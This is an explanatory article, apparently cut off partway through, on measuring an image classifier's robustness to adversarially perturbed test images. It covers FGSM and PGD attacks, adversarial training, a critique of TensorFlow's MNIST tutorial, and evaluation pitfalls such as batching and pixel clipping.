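# Measuring a classifier's robustness on adversarially perturbed test images

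## What it means for a classifier to be robust

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images it was not trained on, but this measures its performance only on ordinary images. A classifier with excellent test accuracy can mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits two groups working independently in 2013 with the method of building such images by gradient optimisation. A classifier is robust to the extent that its correct answers stay the same when images are changed in this way.

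A classifier can have high test accuracy without being at all robust. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe a network that labels 94.78% of test photographs correctly, but 0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives three common reasons to study robustness. The most obvious is security, since an attacker may want to get a malicious program or a spam email past a filter. The second is to learn a system's worst-case behaviour, even when no attacker is expected. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while a deliberate search might find it. The third is to measure progress towards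 human-level perception, since machines are far less robust than people even on tasks where machines are more accurate. According to Salvatore and colleagues, a decade of work has not closed that gap.

### Images, losses and budgets

An image is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $d = 3072$. The classifier, with parameters $\theta$, computes a probability $p(c \mid x)$ for every class $c$ and returns the most probable class, $f(x)$. Its loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images with $f(x) = y$.

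A perturbation $\delta$ is another list of $d$ numbers, which the attacker adds to $x$. To say that $\delta$ is small, one needs a norm, and two are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm the evaluator allows. Together with the requirement that the result still be an image, it fixes the set of allowed perturbations:

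$$S(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \in [0,1]^d\}.$$

The two norms allow different perturbations. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change all 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each by at most about 0.031. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, the attacker may change one value from 0 to 1, or shift every value by about 0.027. A budget reported as "ε = 8" or "ε = 0.5" therefore can't be interpreted unless the evaluator also states the norm and the pixel scale.

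### Robust accuracy, and why an attack only bounds it from above

Robust accuracy is a worst case. An image counts towards it only if the model gives the right label for every allowed perturbation:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta \in S(x_i)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because $\delta = 0$ is always allowed, and it can't rise as $\varepsilon$ grows. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the same quantity in terms of distance. Every image has a smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong, and $\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)$ is the share of images for which its size is greater than $\varepsilon$. Plotted against $\varepsilon$, robust accuracy starts at clean accuracy and descends.

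The trouble is the phrase "for all". With 8-bit pixels and a budget of 8 levels up or down, each value has up to 17 settings, and a CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ allowed variants, a number nearly 3,800 digits long. No one can check them. An attack is a procedure for picking out a few promising candidates, and the two possible outcomes of running it are not equally informative. If the model mislabels a candidate, that image is definitely not robust. If the model labels every candidate correctly, the image may be robust, or the attack may have looked in the wrong places. Every truly robust image survives the attack, and some others may survive too, so for any attack $A$

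$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) \le \mathrm{Acc}_A(\varepsilon),$$

where the right-hand side is the accuracy under that attack.

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and attack A makes it mislabel 30 of those 90. Its accuracy under A is 60%. Attack B also makes it mislabel 30 of the 90, including 20 that it mislabeled under A. The model labels only 50 images correctly under both attacks, so the estimate of its robust accuracy drops to 50%. Adding a third attack could lower the estimate further but could not raise it.

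A low score is therefore better evidence than a high one. The 0% in the example from Salvatore and colleagues is exact, because accuracy can't go below zero. Any score above zero could fall if someone finds a stronger attack, as people often have. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe accuracy under attack as a tractable surrogate for the true worst case, and warn that a model may do well on the surrogate but not in the worst case. They attacked several recently proposed defences with gradient-free optimisers and reduced the defended models' accuracy to near zero.

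*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that the bound on a model's robustness depends on the attack, and that the attack may not be independent of the model, especially if the model was trained with a similar attack. The gap between measured and true robustness can then be narrow for one model and wide for another, so comparing their scores confuses how robust the models are with how well the attack suits each one.

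Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but most evaluations rely on attacks, which give an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues explain that the proofs often require a specially designed network and apply only to the images checked.

### FGSM and PGD

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, with the parameters held fixed. Training instead uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, in order to lower the loss. Each of the $d$ entries of $g$ is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases.

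The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They approximated the loss near $x$ by a straight line, $L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, each term of the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ equals $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as $g_i$. So the best perturbation for the approximate loss is

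$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

In words: find out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it hurts the model, then move all of them by the full budget in the harmful direction. The predicted rise in loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. That sum has one term per pixel value, which is why thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large effect. (Some papers print the formula with a minus sign. That is the targeted form, which lowers the loss for a wrong label that the attacker has chosen.)

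This example uses a four-pixel classifier, which is small enough to work through by hand. Its score is $z = w \cdot x + b$, with $w = (3, -2, 4, -1)$ and $b = -1.4$. It predicts "yes" when $z > 0$, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The image below has the true label "yes" and a score of 0.5, so the model correctly predicts "yes", with probability 0.62. The perturbation limit is $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

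| Pixel | Value | Loss gradient | Step | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −1.13 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.55 | +0.76 | +0.1 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.70 | −1.51 | −0.1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | +0.38 | +0.1 | 0.50 |

The new score is 0.3 − 1.3 + 2.4 − 0.5 − 1.4 = −0.5. The probability of "yes" falls to 0.38 and the model is wrong. (Had pixel 2 started at 0.95, the step would have taken it to 1.05, outside the valid range, and the evaluator would have clipped it back to 1.)

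The direction of the step matters more than its size. Moving each of these four pixels up or down by 0.1 gives 16 possible perturbations, and only three of them flip the classifier's answer. With thousands of pixels, the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so random noise becomes a very weak attack.

For a linear score like this one, FGSM finds the allowed perturbation that lowers the score the most, here by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 1.0$. The model withstands any $\ell_\infty$ budget below 0.05 and fails above it. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the attack on a linear model of this type that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

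A deep network's loss is curved, so the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$, and a full-sized step may overshoot or go in the wrong direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as a method designed for speed, with no claim to be optimal. Carlini and colleagues add that it should never be the only attack in an evaluation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack starts from a random point $x^0$ among the allowed images and repeats

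$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step uses the gradient at the current image $x^t$, which gives the attack its advantage over FGSM. The step size $\alpha$ is usually well below $\varepsilon$. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) requires $\alpha \ge \varepsilon/k$ for $k$ steps, since otherwise an attack that starts at the original image could never reach the edge of its budget. The projection $\Pi$ maps the result to the nearest allowed image. For $\ell_\infty$, it clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to between 0 and 1. FGSM is the special case of one step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$ and no random start.

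In the $\ell_2$ norm, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$, instead of its signs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which describes a widely used software library, gives the matching projection, which multiplies the total perturbation $\delta$ by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ if it is longer than $\varepsilon$. In the four-pixel example, the FGSM perturbation has $\ell_2$ length 0.2. An $\ell_2$ step of the same length lowers the score by 1.10, compared with 1.00 for FGSM, because it changes the pixels with large weights more. It moves pixel 3 by 0.146, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

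To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much better perturbations. They conceded that isolated maxima with far higher loss could still exist. The conjecture also provides little assurance of robustness under gradient masking, when a model's gradients no longer lead towards the perturbations that would fool it.

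### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on unmodified images small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

The result is the base model. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, puts a maximum inside the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

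The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer problem by choosing parameters that keep even that loss low. In practice, the trainer runs an attack such as PGD against the current parameters on each batch of images, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels. Each update changes the model, so the trainer has to compute new perturbations instead of reusing old ones. With ten-step PGD, each update takes roughly eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. NIST lists this extra computation as a drawback of the method, along with the lower accuracy on clean images that usually results.

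Goodfellow and colleagues derived a closed form for the inner maximum for the linear classifier. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the ordinary loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$ and the adversarial loss is $\log(1 + e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - yz})$, where $\|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|$. The ordinary loss is small when the score $z$ is well on the correct side of zero. Adversarial training first subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin $yz$. The four-pixel image has a margin of 0.5, which falls to −0.5 after subtracting 1.0. The image then counts as a mistake, so training would have to enlarge the margin or shrink the weights.

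For deep networks, the inner maximum cannot feasibly be computed, so training uses the perturbation that the attack finds instead. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM, with equal weight on clean and perturbed images. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, their network's error on FGSM images at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error stayed at 86% to 90%. Training on FGSM images therefore helped, but the 17.9% was measured with the same attack used in training, and by the argument above the worst-case error can only be higher. Mądry and colleagues used PGD in the inner loop and reported accuracies of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

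### Whose gradients

Nothing in the FGSM formula requires that the model supplying the gradient be the model under test. Call the supplier the reference model and the model under test the target model. The evaluator computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}, x, y)\big)$$

and then checks whether $f_{\mathrm{target}}(x') = y$. If the two are the same model, this is a white-box attack. If they differ, it is a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that perturbations made for one model also fool another, which they often do. When an evaluator makes one set of perturbed images with a base model's gradients and scores both the base model and an adversarially trained model on it, the first score comes from a white-box attack and the second from a transfer attack.

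White-box and transfer perturbations both lie inside $S(x)$, so accuracy under either attack is an upper bound on the target's robust accuracy. The transfer bound is usually looser because transfer attacks search for perturbations without using the target's loss. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy under white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks.

Security researchers classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge slightly differently. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A transfer attack can be black-box or grey-box, depending on how closely the reference model copies the target.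 Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. Robustness here means withstanding everything a white-box attacker could try, so a model that has survived only one white-box attack may still be fooled by a transferred one.

### What a norm budget leaves out

A norm is a convenient but rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the norm ball a threat model rather than a complete theory of perceptual similarity, and counts the choice of norm and radius among the modelling assumptions. The significance of a given $\varepsilon$ also depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues could justify $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper and people still read the perturbed digits easily. That justification does not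 extend to photographs, where intermediate pixel values carry much of the detail.

Perturbations of equal norm can also differ in whether they change what the image shows, and therefore its true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) compares perturbations of both kinds at the same $\ell_\infty$ size. A budget large enough to include all the harmless perturbations also includes some that should change the classifier's answer, and a model that never changed its answer would be wrong on those. Perfect robust accuracy at a large $\varepsilon$ may therefore be undesirable as well as unattainable.

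Many harmless changes fall far outside any small perturbation budget. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes a large share of its pixel values, some by nearly the full range, but people still recognize the object. *TaFD* (2026) lists rotations, translations, smooth deformations and changes made with generative models as such attacks, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds natural variation in lighting and weather.

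Even among norm-based definitions of robustness, the choice of norm and $\varepsilon$ can change which model ranks highest. Scionis and colleagues note that a model robust to faint changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels. When they moved $\varepsilon$ away from the value used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, 17 models shifted by at least five places on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$.

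Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited, but they defend it because it is precise enough to test and because they think a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic adversary with more freedom. This seems right, but passing the test does not show that a model would withstand such an adversary. Real attackers may not keep their changes within a norm bound at all. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using gradients.

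## The basic test, worked through on handwritten digits

The simplest form of the test generates one set of perturbed images from the base model's gradients and scores both models on it. The TensorFlow tutorial *Adversarial regularization for image classification* contains a complete example that takes about three minutes to train on a machine without a graphics card. It perturbs MNIST digits with a single gradient step, as does PyTorch's tutorial on adversarial examples.

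### The two models

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels with one grey value per pixel, so $d = 784$. The files store these values as integers from 0 to 255, and the code divides them by 255. The classifier is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns. It has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 93,322 parameters.

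TensorFlow trains this network twice, each time from new random weights, with five passes through the training images in batches of 32. One copy is the base model, which minimises the cross-entropy on unmodified images. The other copy minimises

$$L(\theta, x, y) + 0.2\, L(\theta, x', y), \qquad x' = x + 0.2\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The 0.2 before the loss is a weight, unrelated to the 0.2 before the sign, which is the budget $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, equal to 51 of the 255 grey levels. TensorFlow describes this copy as adversarially regularised because the loss on perturbed images is added to the ordinary loss as a penalty. The penalty is fairly mild compared with that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who weighted the two losses equally. Each pass through the training set took 21 seconds, compared with 13 for the base model, because the network also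 has to process a perturbed version of every image.

Anyone adapting the code should set the step size and the norm explicitly. According to TensorFlow's reference page, the defaults are a step size of 0.001 and the $\ell_2$ norm. The tutorial's step changes up to 784 values by 0.2 each, so its $\ell_2$ length can reach 0.2 × √784 = 5.6. The default step is up to 5,600 times shorter, so it would change almost no predictions and both models would look robust. The short recap at the top of the tutorial is also a poor template, because it uses a step of 0.05 and contains typos that stop it from running.

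### The evaluation loop

The library adds the adversarial loss to a model through a wrapper, and TensorFlow reuses the same wrapper to attack the test images. Wrapping the trained base model produces the reference model, which keeps the base model's weights unless someone calls the training function. The wrapper's `perturb_on_batch` function perturbs a batch of images. TensorFlow's *nsl.lib.gen_adv_neighbor*, the reference page for the underlying operation, gives the formula as the input plus the step size times the normalised gradient. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the normalised gradient is the sign of the gradient, so the formula is FGSM. The library can also take several steps or start from a random point, but the tutorial uses neither option.

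In outline, the whole test is:

```
put every model in inference mode; do not update any weights
correct[m] = 0 for each target model m
total = 0

for each batch of test images x with true labels y:
    g     = gradient, with respect to x, of the reference model's
            loss summed over the batch
    x_adv = clip(x + eps * sign(g), 0, 1)
    for each target model m:
        correct[m] += number of images in x_adv that m labels correctly
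    total += number of images in the batch

report correct[m] / total for each m
```

Clipping keeps every pixel between black and white, as in a real image. The library clips automatically if the user supplies limits, but the TensorFlow tutorial supplies none and instead clips inside the loop, before scoring, so that both models receive identical images. The loop also saves every perturbed image, label and prediction. The tutorial then displays the first batch to show that a person can still read the digits.

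### What the four accuracies measure

The current version of the tutorial records a run from October 2023. Its Indonesian translation, TensorFlow's *Regularisasi permusuhan untuk klasifikasi gambar*, records a January 2022 run of the same notebook with the same settings.

| Measurement | Model | 2023 run | 2022 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Base | 99.18% | 98.91% |
| Clean accuracy | Adversarially regularised | 98.98% | 99.23% |
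| Accuracy on perturbed images | Base | 51.49% | 46.63% |
| Accuracy on perturbed images | Adversarially regularised | 95.10% | 95.46% |

The 51.49% accuracy is a white-box result, because the attack used the base model's own gradients. The model misclassified at least 4,769 of the 9,918 images it had labelled correctly before the attack. The 51.49% is an upper bound on robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and probably a loose one, because the attack took only one step.

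The 95.10% is a transfer result, because the attack chose the perturbations for their effect on the base model. They made the adversarially regularised model misclassify at least 388 of the 9,898 images it had classified correctly. Nobody searched for perturbations that would fool this model, so its robust accuracy could be well below 95.10%.

TensorFlow concludes from these results that adversarial learning makes a model more robust. This is probably true of the two models here, but the gap of 43.61 percentage points does not measure how much more robust one is than the other, because only the base model faced perturbations tailored to it. The tutorial also uses the same step size and norm in the test as in training. The adversarially regularised model had therefore been trained on one-step perturbations of the same size, although those were computed from its own gradients, not the base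 model's.

The 2022 run gives some idea of how much the results depend on chance. The base model's accuracy on perturbed images was nearly five points lower than in 2023, while the other model's differed by less than half a point. Both runs used the same 10,000 test images, so the choice of images can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is randomness in training, which starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, though the software versions also differed. Retraining the base model also changes its gradients, so each run tested its models on different perturbed images.

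Chance alone could also explain the gap in clean accuracy. In 2023 the base model labelled 20 more clean images correctly than the other model, and in 2022 it labelled 32 fewer. These runs therefore provide no evidence that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on MNIST, though it may do so on harder images.

### The accuracy that the tutorial leaves out

A fair comparison requires the adversarially regularised model's accuracy under an attack that uses its own gradients, which the tutorial does not report. The closest figure is the scaled adversarial loss in the evaluation log, which was 0.0392 in the 2023 run. TensorFlow's *nsl.keras.adversarial_loss* defines the adversarial loss as the ordinary loss on images perturbed with the model's own gradient. The logged value is this loss multiplied by the weight of 0.2, so the loss itself is 0.0392 / 0.2 = 0.196. The same model's loss on clean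 images was 0.0312, so one-step perturbations computed from its own gradient raised its average loss about sixfold.

A reader who overlooks the weight could easily misread the log as showing that the attack had hardly any effect, because the scaled figure of 0.0392 is only slightly above 0.0312.

The loss gives a rough lower bound on the missing accuracy. When a model mislabels an image, some wrong label is at least as probable as the right one, so $p(y \mid x)$ is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If the model mislabels a share $e$ of the images, the average loss is at least $0.693e$. The average loss here was 0.196, so the model mislabeled at most 0.196 / 0.693, or about 28%, of the images. Its accuracy under this attack was therefore at least about 72%, but the loss alone can't show where it lay between 72% and 100%.

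The clean results allow a narrower guess. On clean images, the model misclassified 1.02% of the test set with an average loss of 0.0312, or about 3.1 units of loss per error. At the same ratio, a loss of 0.196 would correspond to an error rate of about 6%, or an accuracy of about 94%. But perturbed images may have a different ratio of loss to errors. For example, an attack that leaves many images barely on the correct side of the decision boundary raises the loss without adding errors. The 0.196 also comes from slightly different images than those in the main test, because the tutorial sets no clipping limits for this loss and some pixels fell outside the valid range.

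The adversarially regularised model already has the wrapper, so calling `perturb_on_batch` on it, instead of on the reference model, gives images made with its own gradients. The rest of the loop can stay the same. The example code in MIT (2023) similarly defines a single attack procedure that takes the model as an argument, then applies it to several models. The resulting accuracy would be comparable with the base model's 51.49%, but it would still be only a white-box accuracy against a one-step attack of the kind the model trained on.

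### Labels, modes and weights

This test should use the true label in the loss. The reference model's predicted label would give the same result on images that the model classifies correctly, but on the others, the attack would push the image away from a wrong answer and might push it onto the right one. In the 2023 run, this could have affected the base model's score on at most 82 images. For a classifier with 60% clean accuracy, it could affect 40% of the test set. Some training code uses predicted labels so that a model can't learn to infer the true label from the perturbation, but that reason doesn't apply to an evaluation.

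The tutorial stores each batch's images and labels together, so the library prints a warning that it cannot perturb the labels. The warning is harmless because, according to TensorFlow, the attack changes only floating-point inputs, not integers. The loop then removes the labels before passing the images to the models.

Dropout and batch normalisation, two common types of layer, behave differently in training and in use, so the evaluator should put every model in inference mode, both when computing gradients and when scoring. Dropout switches off a random part of the network during training. If it stays on in the test, the gradient and the prediction come from different random versions of the network, so the attack becomes weaker and the score changes from run to run. Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network. In training mode it uses averages over the current batch, so the prediction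 for one image depends on the other images in its batch. It also updates its stored averages, so running the test changes the model. The tutorial's network has neither type of layer, but many networks for photographs have at least one.

The weights must also stay fixed. Some libraries compute gradients for the weights as well as the image, but these don't change the model unless an optimiser uses them to update the weights. The reference model in the MNIST tutorial has an optimiser, but it never runs because the loop never calls the training function.

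### Gradients for a whole batch

Software usually computes one loss for the whole batch, often the average over its $B$ images. This raises the question of whether an image's perturbation depends on the size of its batch. In inference mode, the loss on one image doesn't depend on the pixels of another, so

$$\nabla_{x_j}\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} L(\theta, x_k, y_k)\Big) = \frac{1}{B}\,\nabla_{x_j} L(\theta, x_j, y_j).$$

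Averaging the loss divides every entry of the gradient by $B$ but doesn't change its sign. FGSM uses only the sign, so it produces the same perturbation whether the code averages the loss, sums it or handles each image separately.

Very small gradients are an exception. An attack in Captum, a PyTorch library for explaining models' predictions, treats gradient entries below a threshold as zero. Dividing by 32 can take an entry below that threshold, and the attack then leaves that pixel unchanged. The same thing can happen without a threshold if the entry becomes too small for the computer to represent. Summing the loss, as in the outline above, avoids the division.

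The $\ell_2$ norm leaves more room for error, because the code has to divide each image's gradient by that gradient's own length. Suppose a batch holds two images whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, and the budget is 1 per image. Dividing each gradient by its own length gives two perturbations of length 1. Dividing both by the length of the whole batch's gradient, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, gives perturbations of length 0.6 and 0.8, so the batch as a whole has a perturbation of length 1 instead of each image having one. In a batch of 32 images with equally long gradients, each perturbation would be only $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 18%, of the intended length. The reported accuracy would be too high, and it would rise with the batch size.

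Code that multiplies the gradient by a step size without normalising it has a similar problem. If the loss is averaged over the batch, an image in a batch of 16 moves twice as far as the same image in a batch of 32.

### Adding up the results

The evaluator should count correct answers over the whole test set and divide once at the end. Averaging the batch accuracies can give a different answer when the last batch is smaller. The MNIST test set divides into 312 batches of 32 and a final batch of 16, so each of the last 16 images would count about twice as much as any other image. The error here can't exceed 0.16 percentage points, but it can be much larger in a small test. Suppose a model is tested on 100 images in batches of 32, 32, 32 and 4, and gets 16 right in each large batch and all 4 right in the small one. Its accuracy is 52%, but the average of the four batch accuracies is 62.5%.

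A single batch of 32 images is too small to judge a model by, and even 10,000 images leave some sampling error. In the first batch, the base model labelled 16 perturbed images correctly in the 2023 run (50%) and 11 in the 2022 run (34%).

### Three controls to run first

A mistake in the loop usually produces a plausible number instead of an error message. Before interpreting any result, the evaluator can catch many of these mistakes by doing three quick runs, each with one change to the loop.

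**Unperturbed images.** Without the attack and the clipping, each model should reproduce its known clean accuracy exactly on the original images. For the 2023 run, that means 9,918 and 9,898 correct answers. If one model falls short, it may be in training mode or expect pixel values on a different scale. If both fall to about 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits, the labels probably no longer match their images. TensorFlow's tutorial computes its clean accuracies with a separate evaluation function, so it does not check its loop this way.

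Running the complete attack with **ε = 0**, including the gradient and clipping steps, should give the same predictions as the unperturbed run. Comparing them image by image catches changes that cancel out in the total accuracy. A mismatch means that something other than the perturbation is altering the images or the models. The clipping range may be wrong for the data, batch normalisation may be updating its averages, or a random start may be using a fixed size instead of $\varepsilon$. This run also exposes NaN gradients, because zero times NaN is still NaN.

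A check with **random noise of the same size** replaces the sign of the gradient with a random choice of +1 or −1 for each pixel, keeps $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and clips as before. Random signs are better than random values spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, which give a perturbation only about 58% as long in the $\ell_2$ norm before clipping. Accuracy should fall much less than under the gradient attack. If the base model does about as badly on noise as on the attack, either the code is not using the gradient correctly or the budget is so large that almost any change of that size ruins the image. If the base model does better under attack than on clean images, the code has probably subtracted the step instead of adding it, which moves each image towards its correct label.

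## Keeping perturbed images in the valid pixel range

The MNIST test clips every perturbed image to between 0 and 1 before either model labels it. Leaving out the clipping causes no error message, because a network still computes an output for a pixel value of 1.2, but the resulting score is no longer a bound on robust accuracy. Clipping at the wrong point in the attack is a less obvious mistake that can waste much of the attack's budget and make the model look more robust than it is.

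### Why out-of-range values spoil the test

A pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white. An 8-bit file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so it can't store a value of 1.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, which would be level 267.75. An attacker who could bypass the image file and feed arbitrary numbers into the network would have access that the test doesn't cover, and would also have little reason to keep the perturbation within $\varepsilon$.

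The training images contain no pixel values below 0 or above 1, so training doesn't directly constrain how the network handles them. A wrong answer on an image with such values shows that the network extrapolates badly, whereas the test is meant to measure whether a small change to a valid image fools it.

The four-pixel classifier from earlier, with score $z = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 4x_3 - x_4 - 1.4$, shows how clipping can change a result. Suppose the image is (0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5) and its true label is "yes". The score is 0.9, so the model is right. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ produces (−0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6), which has a score of −0.1, so the model is wrong. But the first pixel is now below the valid minimum of 0. Clipping returns it to 0, which raises the score to 0.2 and makes the model right again. For a linear score, the clipped FGSM image has the lowest score of any allowed image, so the model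 is robust on this image at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, although a test without clipping would count it as a failure.

Without clipping, some of the attack's images lie outside the allowed set $S(x)$, so the measured accuracy can fall below the true robust accuracy. The scores also stop being comparable, because how far the attack can push pixels out of the valid range depends on the images. With a small budget, it can't push any pixel of a mid-grey photograph out of range, but it can do so to every black pixel of an MNIST digit. Two evaluators who both report $\varepsilon = 0.2$ have run different tests if only one of them clipped.

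Clipping can be the wrong choice in studies with a purpose other than measuring robustness. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged perturbations from many models to see whether recognisable shapes would appear, and deliberately left their images unclipped. Clipping prevents a pixel already at 1 from increasing, so the perturbation has to be zero or negative wherever the original is brightest. They displayed the perturbations with the sign reversed, so clipping would have made these areas bright and left a faint copy of the original image in the perturbation. The accuracies reported in the study aren't strictly comparable with results from a clipped test, because its budget of 0.02 allowed pixel values to lie up to 0.02 outside the valid range.

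### When every pixel has its own budget

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the budget and the valid range together confine each perturbed value $x'_i$ to a single interval:

$$\max(0,\, x_i - \varepsilon) \;\le\; x'_i \;\le\; \min(1,\, x_i + \varepsilon).$$

This interval always contains $x_i$, so it is never empty. Each pixel's interval is independent of the other pixels, so the projection $\Pi$ in PGD finds the nearest allowed image by clipping each value to its own interval.

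Code often does this with two clips, one to the budget and one to the valid range, and their order doesn't matter. Suppose the attack proposes a value $v$ above $x_i$. Neither lower limit has any effect, because $x_i$ is at or above both. Each clip only reduces the value to its upper limit if the value is larger, so both orders give $\min(v,\, x_i + \varepsilon,\, 1)$. The same argument works for values below $x_i$, with the upper and lower limits swapped. For example, if $x_i = 0.95$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $v = 1.2$, clipping to the budget first gives 1.05 and then 1, while clipping to the range first gives 1, which the second clip doesn't change. This assumes that the original image is in the valid range, so the limits must be in the same units as the pixels.

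The limits depend only on the original image, so the attack can compute them once:

```
lower = max(0, x - eps)
upper = min(1, x + eps)

for each step:
    g     = gradient of the loss at x_adv
    x_adv = min(max(x_adv + alpha * sign(g), lower), upper)
```

A common mistake is to recompute `lower` and `upper` around `x_adv` at every step. If the step size is large enough, each step can then move a pixel by the full amount the test allows, so ten steps can move it up to ten times that far.

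Because MNIST images have a black background, clipping cancels a large part of the FGSM step. Suppose 600 of a digit's 784 pixels are black and the loss gradient is negative at half of those. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ subtracts 0.2 from these 300 pixels, and clipping resets them to 0. At most 484 pixels then change, and the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length falls from 5.6 to at most 4.4.

Clipped FGSM is still the best allowed perturbation for the linear approximation of the loss, because each term $g_i\delta_i$ is as large as its interval permits. When clipping limits the change to a black pixel, the unused part of $\varepsilon$ can't be moved to another pixel, because the $\ell_\infty$ constraint already lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$.

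### How clipping uses up a shared budget

In the $\ell_2$ norm, all the pixels share one budget, and whatever clipping removes from one pixel could have gone to another.

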